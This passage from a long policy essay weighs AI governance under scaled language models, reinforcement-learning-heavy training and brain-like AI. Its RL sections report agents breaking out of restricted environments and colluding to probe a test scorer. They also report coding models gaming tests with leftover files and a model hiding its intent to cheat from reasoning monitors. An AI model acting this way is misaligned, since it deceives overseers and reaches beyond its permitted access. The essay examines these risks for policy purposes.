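| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 71% |
| Transformers (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 53% |
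| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years 4 months | 38% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 14% |

A sceptic such as Gary Marcus, who expects AGI to combine deep learning with something quite different, could reasonably choose the bottom row. The list is also uneven. It jumps from 1967 to 2010, leaving out the work of the 1980s that made networks with several layers practical to train, and then names three advances in the next 14 years. Progress may have sped up, but people also notice more milestones in the recent past, before anyone knows which ones will matter.

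The argument also has a gap, because the formula estimates when any advance as important as the transformer will arrive, while the sceptics are waiting for one that supplies what language models lack. If only one in three such advances would supply it, the chance of getting it within three years falls from 25 per cent to about 8 per cent, ignoring the small possibility of two advances in that time.

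Alexander thinks the wait is probably shorter than his formula suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will soon add to their work. But François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize for progress toward AGI, criticizes the industry's heavy investment in language models and claims that OpenAI set back progress to AGI by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). If nearly all the new researchers work on language models, their numbers will do little to bring forward an alternative. Neither man supports his claim with a count of how many researchers work on each approach, which would help settle the question.

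For a government planning ten years ahead, the estimates in the last column run from 14 to 83 per cent, a range too wide to rank policies by expected value. But even a 14 per cent chance is a serious risk for a law that would stop working if the paradigm changed. The estimates therefore justify including other paradigms among the scenarios, though they are too imprecise to determine how much weight those paradigms deserve.

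### The case for several routes, and the case for one

RAND's *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argued for preparing for more than one route to AGI. According to the summary in AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025), the RAND researchers thought that "hyperscaling", the continual enlargement of language models, had basic flaws. Language models could give wrong answers confidently. They often relied on memorised answers and made mistakes when someone reworded a simple problem. High-quality text was finite, and energy was becoming too expensive. The researchers recommended that the United States spread its effort in the race against China and support alternatives such as brain-inspired computing and neural networks with the laws of physics built in.

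Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up language models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. LeCun and others point to how much experience machines need. Transformer's reporter qualified for a driving test in Florida after 50 hours of supervised practice, while the AI that drives Waymo's taxis has covered more than 200 million miles and still makes odd mistakes.

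The opposing view is that scaled language models will be enough to reach advanced AI, or will at least reach it first. Transformer's 2026 article finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. The shortage of text mainly limits pretraining, and developers have found other uses for computing power. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, made this point after reports in late 2024 that pretraining gains were levelling off, and noted that Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected later training stages to overtake pretraining in computing cost. Alexander adds that the leading companies have little reason to risk money on anything else while more computing power still improves language models. If progress stalled, he expects that they would try ideas they already have, within months find one that worked, and resume the old pace.

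Events since 2024 have strengthened this side's case, though not decisively. In 2024 the newsletter AI as Normal Technology said there was "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". Companies then added large amounts of RL and inference compute, so they never tested scaling pretraining alone, and both sides can claim to have been right.

A regulator doesn't need to predict which approach will lead to AGI. If Alexander is correct that a new paradigm would take over at the same pace, the date of AGI would barely change, but the new systems might still learn after release, hide their reasoning, or run on cheap machines. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States prioritize avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes on the way to AGI.

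Still, planning for several routes takes up analysts' scarce time, and a legislature that debates brain-like AI for a year may leave today's language models without rules in the meantime. Someone who is confident that those models will become dangerous within two years has good reason to object. Our set of scenarios only partly addresses this objection. It includes scaled language models as one of the four scenarios, so a policy that ignores existing systems can't score well overall.

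### Errors that spoil a set of scenarios

Two scenarios are usually too few. Readers tend to treat one as the good future and the other as the bad, or to plan for something halfway between. With AI, the halfway point may be meaningless. A rule designed for systems that need a medium-sized data centre could miss those that run on a few ordinary machines and be too weak for those that fill the largest data centres.

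Larger sets of scenarios can also fail if every scenario assumes the same kind of AI. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight futures, in which AGI development is more or less centralised and different countries gain or lose power. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) divides the future into phases according to whether the United States, China, both or neither has AGI. Both sets suit questions about international power, which they were designed to address. A drafter who used them to test a compute rule would learn something about how many actors there might be, but might never consider what happens if AGI needs little computing power or keeps learning after release.

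The most tempting error is to build scenarios that favour a policy. Without saying anything false, a supporter of the compute rule can write five futures in which AI depends on giant data centres, and an opponent can write five in which it runs on laptops. Some planners start from a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would produce it, a method called backcasting. This is a reasonable way to plan toward an agreed goal, but it can't test a policy, because it assumes the policy will succeed.

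Analysts can make such bias less likely by settling the scenarios before anyone scores the policies, asking each policy's opponents to write one, and checking that every policy has at least one scenario in which it should do poorly. In the running example, the compute rule should do poorly with low-compute brain-like AI. The preparedness programme should do poorly wherever harm comes faster than hospitals and power companies can respond, or where one developer's system is so capable that stopping its release would have been the only effective defence.

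The share of scenarios with a given feature doesn't show how likely that feature is. Three of the four scenarios here need very large data centres, but that doesn't make the chance of such a future 75 per cent. The count reflects a decision to study three kinds of data-centre AI separately. Splitting the low-compute scenario into four versions would put low-compute scenarios in the majority without making a low-compute future any more likely.

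## What changes if advanced AI is trained mainly by reinforcement learning

In the RL-heavy scenario, the leading systems gain most of their ability by attempting tasks and earning reward. The companies and data centres are much the same as in the scaled-language-model scenario, but the training signal is different, which affects what a finished system tries to do and how well outsiders can check it.

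### Learning from text and learning from reward

In pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) at each point in a passage. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the token the writer used more probable. A passage of 10,000 tokens supplies about 10,000 of these corrections.

RL works differently:

1. Trainers give the model a task, such as repairing a program, inside an environment, a simulated workplace with files and tools.
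2. The model makes several attempts.
3. A scorer, often another program, gives each attempt a reward. It might give 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0 if it fails.
4. The training procedure makes the steps in better-than-average attempts more likely and the steps in worse-than-average attempts less likely.

Suppose two attempts out of eight pass. The average reward is 0.25, so in a simplified version of the usual calculation, each passing attempt gets a push of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failing attempt gets −0.25. The push applies to the whole attempt, so if the model passed once by rewriting a test it couldn't satisfy, training strengthens that trick as much as the honest repair. If all eight attempts pass, every push is zero and the model learns nothing, so trainers have to keep finding harder tasks.

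Reward also carries little information. An attempt may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and end in a single score, which doesn't show which step helped. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that RL provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information per hour of training as pretraining does. But RL can teach a model things that nobody has written down, because the model doesn't need a human example to copy.

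### Rewards that miss their purpose

Trainers can reward a model only for what a scorer measures, which may differ from what they want. If it does, the trainers have misspecified the reward, and the model may learn to earn it without doing what they wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

Cursor, a company that makes programming software, describes two cases of reward hacking in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, its account of a coding model released in May 2026. Cursor had created training tasks by deleting a feature from a working program, asking the model to write it again, and scoring the result with the program's own tests. In one task, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code's definition. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct another developer's software interface. Cursor caught both with automated monitoring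 and observed that the workarounds grew more sophisticated as the model improved. Two cases from one company don't show how common reward hacking is, but they suggest that more capable models need more careful scoring.

Fixing the scorer may not be enough, because a model can carry habits from training into new situations. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour came before the reward. If a model is trained across thousands of environments, working out how it is scored is one habit that could increase its reward in almost all of them.

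An incident in July 2026 looked like an example of this habit. OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack after finding a way to exchange messages. According to METR, their main motive appeared to be to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

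Agents trained with rewards for high scores might well behave like this, but the incident doesn't prove that RL was the cause. Language models are also trained on a lot of text about people who study their examiners, and could have learned the behavior from that text. Only a comparison with similar models trained with less RL would show how much RL contributed.

### Agents that learn from their own experience

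Developers now use RL to refine models already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, want to rely more on RL. Their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* predicted that what agents learn from their own actions would "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems", as quoted by VentureBeat.

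They expected such agents to differ from chatbots in four ways. The agents would have one long stream of experience instead of separate conversations. The agents would act on the world and observe it directly, as well as through dialogue. Their rewards would come from measured results, such as a farm's crop yield, instead of a person's opinion of an answer. They would plan using what they had learned about the consequences of actions, without having to imitate human reasoning.

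Both men now lead companies built on this idea. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, in London, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). By September it had hired four of his former DeepMind colleagues. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that would discover all knowledge for itself, without pretraining. Sutton founded Oak Lab in July with his former student Khurram Javed. Both had worked at John Carmack's Keen Technologies, which also bets on learning during operation, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. These are still ambitions, and Ineffable's valuation reflects investors' hopes rather than evidence that the method works.

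AlphaGo Zero showed that reinforcement learning can work in a narrow setting, but Go has exact rules, a clear winner and a simulator that takes very little compute to run. Sutton and Javed think the real world is too complicated for any simulator. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue that an agent has to keep updating its knowledge for as long as it operates. Cursor, by contrast, trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version. If Sutton's approach wins, regulators may never have a final version of a model to examine, as they still would under Cursor's.

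Training without human text would also revive Bostrom's worry about badly chosen goals, because a superlearner wouldn't start with the descriptions of human values that language models learn from. It might learn a lot about what people want by interacting with them, but its reward would determine whether it learned to act on that knowledge.

### Where the computing power goes

Companies disclose little about how they divide training between pretraining and RL. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord made estimates from public charts. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) measured the energy and computing time behind one family of language models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained small models to find the most productive split. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) compared pretraining and RL for an earlier version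 of its coding model.

| System | Share of training compute | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 (2024) | About 1% on RL | Ord's estimate |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025) | About half on RL | Ord, from a chart xAI showed |
| One complete family of language models | 17% on RL, leaving out some data preparation | *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* |
| Small research models | 20% to 28% on RL worked best | *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* |
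| Composer 1.5 (2026) | More than half on all post-training | Cursor |

For the small models, the best share of training compute to use for RL rose with model size, from about 20 per cent at 50 million parameters to about 28 per cent at 680 million. This suggests that larger training runs should use a larger share for RL. But Composer 2.5 has around a trillion parameters, so extending the trend to leading models would be a guess.

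A single percentage also doesn't show how companies divide compute within RL. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) splits it into generating attempts, scoring them and updating the model, and shows that the best balance depends on the model and the budget. Someone counting training compute has to decide which of these to include. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* found that generating attempts took most of the computing time in the RL stage of the reasoning models it examined. Generating attempts is the same kind of work as answering customers' questions, so an inspector with only a data centre's power and chip records would struggle to tell training from serving customers.

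Training can also pass from one company to another. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. An official asking how much computing power was used to train Composer 2.5 would need figures from two companies in two countries.

### How much ability RL buys

Ord argued that improving a language model through RL takes a lot of computing power. He started from a chart OpenAI published with o1, which plots the model's score on a mathematics competition against computing power. Using a hundred times more computing power for inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while the same increase for RL raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent.

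Ord took the RL line to be half as steep, so the same gain would need four tenfold increases instead of two, or 10,000 times as much RL compute. The scores he read from the chart imply about 3.6 tenfold increases, or roughly 4,300 times as much, so 10,000 is a round number. In a later OpenAI chart, which fits that number better, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 26 to 88 per cent.

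Scaling up RL looked cheap at first because companies started with so little of it. If pretraining costs 1 unit and RL adds 1 per cent, ten times as much RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 units, an increase of about 9 per cent. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, which is 5.5 times as much. Ord concluded that cheap RL scaling was nearly over and that most further gains from computing power would have to come from running models for longer when they are used.

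Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, replied to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It agreed that RL helps largely by enabling models to use longer reasoning well. But OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the chart Ord used, and he had few points for estimating the slopes. Better methods can also change the slope. In one comparison at a much smaller scale, a model trained with an improved RL method gained ability more than twice as fast as one trained with a standard method. RL can also enable a model to do tasks that it couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute.

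Public evidence since then hasn't settled the argument. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress to RL and other post-training on a single base model, GPT-4o. That shows RL could produce large gains from a low starting point, which Ord never denied. OpenAI has since gone back to improving pretraining as well, so the strength of its newest models is weak evidence of what RL alone contributed.

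Regulators should consider what it costs to use an ability as well as what it costs to create it. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 next year and $500 the year after. If testers find that a model can carry out a dangerous attack only at great expense, officials have perhaps a year or two to prepare before many more people can afford it.

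### Tests of a model that keeps getting better

Some of a system's ability now comes from what people do with it after training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of these gains. Users can give the model more inference compute. They can give it better tools and instructions, or connect it to other copies of itself. They can also combine it with something its developer never had, such as a government's secret data on software flaws.

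All three can make a test report too reassuring even if the model never changes. Goemans and colleagues cite a small open model that matched a larger reasoning model, o3-mini, after researchers found a better way to combine the small model's attempts. Goemans and colleagues also report that developers increasingly ask what a person with given resources could get from a model in a given time, rather than what its absolute limit is. A government could write that question into a testing rule, but it would have to update the assumed resources as prices fall. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

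Learning after release would be a larger change. Most language models don't do it, partly because of "catastrophic forgetting", in which learning a new task damages older skills. A model learning something harmless might accidentally lose safety skills it was trained in, such as refusing to help with an attack. A malicious user could also feed it misleading experience. Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable". If he is right, companies will have much less reason to keep their models from learning after release.

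### Goals and reasoning that outsiders can't read

A company's published principles for its model may conflict with the scorers used to train it, which few outsiders see. The principles could tell the model to be honest while the scorers, across thousands of coding environments, reward it for passing tests by any means. An auditor who wanted to know which lesson the model had learned would need the environments, the scorers and records of the tricks that trainers had found the model using. A sample of each would help, but it might miss the scorer that caused the damage.

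Reading a model's written reasoning is another way to check its goals, but RL can make this check less reliable. If training rewards only the final answer, the model has no reason to keep its reasoning readable. In 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that when it trained a model by RL without human examples of reasoning, the model's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to follow. Penalising the model for signs of misbehaviour in its reasoning can make the check even less reliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that a model trained with strong penalties of this kind learned to hide its intention to cheat and kept cheating.

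Models may also write out less of their reasoning. Epoch AI notes that newer models reach the same results with fewer written steps, partly because developers train them to be concise. Still, METR used the agents' reasoning when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, so this evidence was useful in 2026. Whether it stays useful depends partly on what developers reward.

### Training runs that reach the outside world

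Unlike a model in pretraining, which only predicts text, a model in RL training issues commands, and if its environment has a gap, those commands can reach other people's computers before anyone has decided to release the model. The Press Trust of India described such a case in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). During a training run on 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. A duty that begins at release would not have covered that run.

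OpenAI stopped it and said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government sites. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) recounts that OpenAI had already paused RL training aimed at deployment for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and had kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August.

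So a developer can stop even a commercially important RL run. OpenAI controlled the machines, and customers could keep using its existing products while training was stopped. But OpenAI made these decisions itself, after serious incidents, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do if the warning signs were weaker or a rival were close behind. An agent that learns while it works for customers would be harder to pause. Its developer could freeze the learning and leave the agent running, but customers might object if the agent needed to keep learning to do its job.

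### How much of the present system would survive

Some policy writers expected the move away from pretraining to seriously weaken regulation. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that existing rules worked partly because scaling had concentrated advanced AI in a few companies that officials could watch. If progress came from reasoning methods instead, he expected many more companies to build leading systems.

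That hasn't happened among the most capable models. In September 2026, the three highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's general index of ability all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. RL on language models still needs an expensive base model, and if Ord is even roughly right, taking it much further needs vast amounts of computing power. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 specialised chips. Cursor, which began with other developers' models, is now training a much larger one from scratch with SpaceXAI, in a data centre equivalent to a million such chips. Even Ineffable, which rejects pretraining, has turned to Google's cloud for advanced chips (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). Chip sellers, cloud companies and regulators would know where to find all of these developers.

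Their lead over everyone else is shorter than this suggests. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was only six to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability. Epoch AI also estimated that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

In the earlier example, the duty to test systems before release avoided about half the harm. If RL lowers detection from 70 to 50 per cent but leaves coverage and action unchanged, the rough formula gives 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 36 per cent of the harm avoided. That is a serious loss, but much smaller than the fall to 11 per cent when many small groups could build dangerous systems.

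High coverage depends on RL continuing to need large data centres. Oak Lab hopes to remove that need. According to Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, its long-term aim is an agent that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. A single data-centre chip can draw several hundred watts.

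## What changes if advanced AI is brain-like

In the two brain-like scenarios, the leading systems learn roughly as a human brain does. Nobody has built such a system. The case for preparing for one comes mainly from Steven Byrnes, who expects it to need very little computing power and to arrive with almost no warning. If he is right, most current AI rules would not cover it.

### Three technologies with one name

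People use "brain-like" for chips modelled on neurons, for software copies of actual brains, and for algorithms that learn on the brain's principles.

Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons in hardware. Many of their circuits stay idle until a pulse arrives, which saves power on some tasks. In 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, a research machine at Sandia National Laboratories with 1.15 billion artificial neurons. The leading AI companies still train their models on graphics chips and similar processors. If they switched to neuromorphic chips, their data centres might use less electricity and be harder to find. Regulatory thresholds based on floating-point operations would also be a poor measure of computation on these chips, which mostly process pulses. But new chips wouldn't by themselves change how a system learned or what goals it acquired.

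Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain into software. Scientists would have to map the brain's neurons and their connections, then work out how the neurons respond and change. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion connections, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which reviews the field as of 2026. The most advanced model of a whole animal, a worm with about 300 neurons, reproduces basic movements but can't learn. Researchers finished mapping an adult fly's brain in 2024, but nobody has yet mapped a mouse's.

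*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main obstacle to brain emulation. Researchers can map ever larger brains but can record activity across much less of them, and *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* (2025) describes this gap as widening. Mapping is also expensive. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites an estimate of $200–300 million to photograph a mouse brain and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the map, although software is quickly reducing the second cost. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. Even then, each emulation might cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run and need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a common type of data-centre chip, so inspectors would know where to look for one.

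Byrnes uses "brain-like AI" to mean AI that learns the way the brain does, without copying what any one brain has learned. Describing that method takes much less information than describing everything a brain has learned. A map of one person's brain connections would take up about 2 petabytes. The brain's basic design has to fit within the human genome, which has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes for the whole body. But nobody knows how to turn this design into a program. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and the simulations based on them are still rudimentary.

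### The argument from the cortex

The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) treats it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random and accounts for most of human intelligence. People invented farming, computers and rockets with this one brain design, though evolution had not prepared them for any of these. So an algorithm that can do such things must exist, and someone may discover it.

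Byrnes believes that language models use the wrong kind of algorithm. His test is whether an AI could found a company and build it up to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help. He doesn't think further training will ever get language models that far, but he states this as a belief and doesn't argue for it. Someone who expects language models to reach superintelligence first can accept everything he says about the cortex and still reject his forecast. (Superintelligence here means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.)

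The cortex learns, but other parts of the brain supply the drives that make some results better than others. Eating when hungry is good, and pain is bad. A brain-like AI would have a similar division:

1. A learning system builds a model of the world by predicting what it will sense next, and uses the model to imagine plans.
2. A learned "value function" estimates how much reward each plan would bring.
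3. The system acts on the plan with the best estimate.
4. A reward function, written by programmers, scores what happened and corrects the value function.

The closest existing relative is MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019 that learned chess, Go and Atari games without starting from their rules.

Byrnes attaches numbers to his forecast, all of them guesses.

| Question | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
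| When might someone develop brain-like AI? | Probably 5 to 25 years after 2025 |
| What hardware could train a human-level system from scratch? | About one consumer graphics card |
| How long would training take on much more powerful equipment, such as ten H100s? | A couple of weeks |
| How much research separates "seemingly irrelevant" from superintelligence? | 0 to 30 person-years |
| How much time separates them? | 0 to 2 years |
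| How many actors could then train one? | Tens of thousands |

Byrnes bases his hardware estimate on his views about which computations the brain performs. He says that a brain-like system would need a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². Ten H100s at full speed perform about 10¹⁶ operations a second and would finish in 23 days. At a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, they would take about two months, which is longer than Byrnes expects but still affordable for a university department.

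Byrnes's research estimate depends on how a brain-like system would learn. Language models became useful early because they copy human text. A brain-like system would have to learn without that help, so for years language models might be better at everything it could do. Byrnes thinks most of the research would happen during those years, while the work was still obscure. Once the system could reach human-level understanding, its developers could make it larger and faster, copy it, and combine what the copies had learned. If they got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain works. Progress would be slower only if a bottleneck let the system impress people but kept it well short of superintelligence, and Byrnes can't think of one.

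Thirty person-years is two years' work for a team of 15. According to Byrnes, *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same gap.

### What governments could still do

If tens of thousands of groups could train superintelligence, inspecting large data centres would help very little. Byrnes thinks it's probably slightly better for governments to know where those data centres are and what code they run. He considers ten H100s almost impossible to track.

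Stopping the research at an earlier stage would mean controlling academics who experiment with small models and publish their papers and code. Byrnes thinks this is so unlikely that discussing it wastes time. He recalls that the United States once restricted exports of an algorithm, but the restrictions failed to stop it spreading and a court found them unconstitutional. He also worries that campaigns against language models help researchers who want to replace those models, because these researchers can present themselves as allies.

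Rules that apply at release might never take effect. Developers who need little computing power also need little revenue, so their engineers could improve the system instead of preparing a product. Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive while developers are still experimenting, before they have released anything or even used the system much themselves. A developer that is far ahead and has kept its work secret could slow down to run more tests, but he expects this to gain months at best. He therefore wants safety researchers to prepare while brain-like AI still looks irrelevant.

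Byrnes mentions a few measures that might help a little. In a footnote to *Foom & Doom 1*, he suggests that governments announce that AI companies can work together on safety without breaking competition law. He adds "maybe something about liability", but says that he has no strong opinion and hasn't thought about it much. Liability would be weak against a small group that couldn't pay for the damage, even if a court could identify the group. Byrnes also supports educating people about dangers from AI other than language models, mainly because it could strengthen safety research.

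The low-compute scenario in the running example is milder than Byrnes's forecast. It has hundreds of capable groups instead of tens of thousands, and doesn't assume superintelligence follows within two years. Byrnes also expects one AI to become able to overpower all its rivals. All four packages would probably fail in that world, so a scenario based on it couldn't help a government choose among them. The milder version is more useful for comparing policies, but it leaves out the worst outcome.

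### Goals that start in code

Reward would shape a brain-like system more deeply than it shapes today's language models, which absorb human habits from text before RL begins. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) illustrates the difference with made-up odds that a model will produce a difficult proof: 1 in 10⁵⁰ before training, 0.1 per cent after pretraining, 1 per cent after training on feedback, and 30 per cent after RL on tasks with checkable answers. Pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 tenfold increases in these odds. The model mostly writes what people would write, and because people who act kindly are usually not hiding a plot, a model that acts kindly is usually not hiding one either.

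A brain-like AI wouldn't automatically copy the behaviour it observes. Byrnes imagines someone watching a man queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but joins the queue only if she already wants some. A brain-like AI could similarly learn a great deal about kindness without acquiring any motive to be kind. Its motives would depend on the reward function its programmers wrote.

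A brain-like system might be easier for regulators to audit because it could have a single reward function, whereas an RL-heavy agent might require them to examine thousands of scorers. Byrnes thinks a good reward function would look like readable code, and he guesses that the equivalent code for human compassion and norm-following would be dozens to hundreds of lines long. A law could require developers to submit their reward functions, but nobody yet knows what a safe one would contain, and regulators couldn't fully tell from the code what the system had learned to pursue.

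Alignment means making an AI's goals match what its developers intend. Byrnes expects this to be much harder with brain-like AI than it has been with language models, partly because reward hacking is a greater danger when reward shapes all of a system's goals. Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the developers didn't intend, as when a game-playing program paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Rewarding only behaviour that human judges approve of wouldn't solve the problem, because a system can earn the same reward by hiding bad behaviour as by behaving well.

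The value function is another source of error because it only estimates reward. Experience would correct many of its mistakes, but a correction would come too late if the system had already copied itself to other computers or rewritten its reward function.

A brain-like AI's work would also be hard to check. Suppose it has spent six months planning a new company. A weaker, trusted AI could inspect one in every thousand of its decisions, but it couldn't tell whether they were sound without knowing what the stronger system had learned in those six months. It might have to repeat most of the project to find out.

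### Whether human-like drives would make AI safer

Byrnes still thinks researchers can make progress, partly because programmers would choose a brain-like AI's drives directly. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, published in July 2026, he considers copying two drives that often lead people to treat each other well. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think a friend is happy and unpleasant to think a friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" operates when the other person is thinking about you. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* explains that it makes people want others to like them and what they are doing. Byrnes thinks it also leads people to take pride in being honest and helpful. He would leave out the drives to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to pick fights.

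Sympathy and the desire for approval could each go wrong in a powerful AI. Sympathy alone might lead it to strap everyone to a table and drip heroin into them. A desire for approval might restrain it, but people may behave honestly partly because others could catch and shame them, which would hardly worry a superintelligence. It might even brainwash people into admiring it. Its sympathy could also be misdirected, so that it cares as little about humans as we do about bacteria, or spends resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes says his ideas need much more scrutiny and still regards the problem as unsolved.

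*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* is more optimistic. It suggests that people constantly simulate what others want and often enjoy satisfying those wants. If so, AI that becomes better at simulating people may also become better aligned. Byrnes's comparison with hunters and soldiers is a good reply, since they too imagine what their targets are thinking, but do so in order to harm them. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safe motives don't have to resemble ours, as long as they produce safe behaviour whenever the AI has a chance to do serious harm. That standard would suit a regulator, because testers can observe behaviour more easily than motives. But a system that kept learning could soon have opportunities to do harm that testers hadn't covered.

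An emulation would at least start with a person's motives. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that an emulation would be mostly aligned "in a sense", but opposes the research. One risk it describes is that an emulated person could become extremely powerful while losing touch with the rest of humanity.

### Objections to a sudden arrival

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, replied to Byrnes in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects developers to build weaker versions of a new method first and combine them with language models. They could also train a brain-like system on far more human examples than any person ever sees. The system would then become useful earlier, on larger machines, and people would have more time to notice it. He expects someone with a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year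 before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

Byrnes replied that copying would interfere with understanding. If Alice hears Bob say something puzzling, she learns more by asking what he means than by repeating it. Byrnes thinks a system that relied on imitation would do no better than a language model. Greenblatt answered that people do learn from one another, and that a machine could do so with more data. Neither had an experiment that could settle the question. A hybrid that clearly outperformed language models would be strong evidence for Greenblatt's view, especially if its abilities then improved gradually.

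They also disagree about what game-playing programs show. Byrnes compares brain-like AI with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess, shogi and Go, because once such a program reaches the level of a skilled human, it needs little further work to surpass everyone. Greenblatt estimates that going from skilled human level to surpassing everyone would take 30 to 300 times more computing power. If brain-like AI followed the same pattern, a developer who reached skilled human level with ten H100 chips would need 300 to 3,000 of them to go far beyond it, and a government could find 3,000 chips more easily than ten.

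Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 3 per cent that a small team with less than the equivalent of 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. He assumed that other groups weren't deliberately holding back. We can infer little from this figure about the slower end of Byrnes's range, where the same change takes up to two years.

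Other commenters questioned whether there is a better algorithm to find. One pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer, including RWKV and Mamba, have matched it without doing much better, which may mean that most gains come from scale, whatever the design. Their similar performance is only weak evidence against Byrnes, because developers train these alternatives to predict text much as they train transformers. The commenter also quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already discovered many of the cortex's secrets. If Millidge is right, the cortex gives us little reason to expect a new paradigm.

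The brain's algorithm may also be less simple than Byrnes supposes. Evolution works by small changes, so the brain may combine, say, 20 innovations that were each useful when they appeared. Researchers might need years to find each one, and a system with only half of them might be impressive but far from superintelligent. If ten innovations remained and each took 20 person-years, finding them would take 200 person-years, nearly seven times Byrnes's upper guess. Byrnes answers that a system missing important parts wouldn't yet impress anyone. Another commenter compared such a system to a modern steam engine rebuilt piece by piece, which may do nothing until the last piece is in place.

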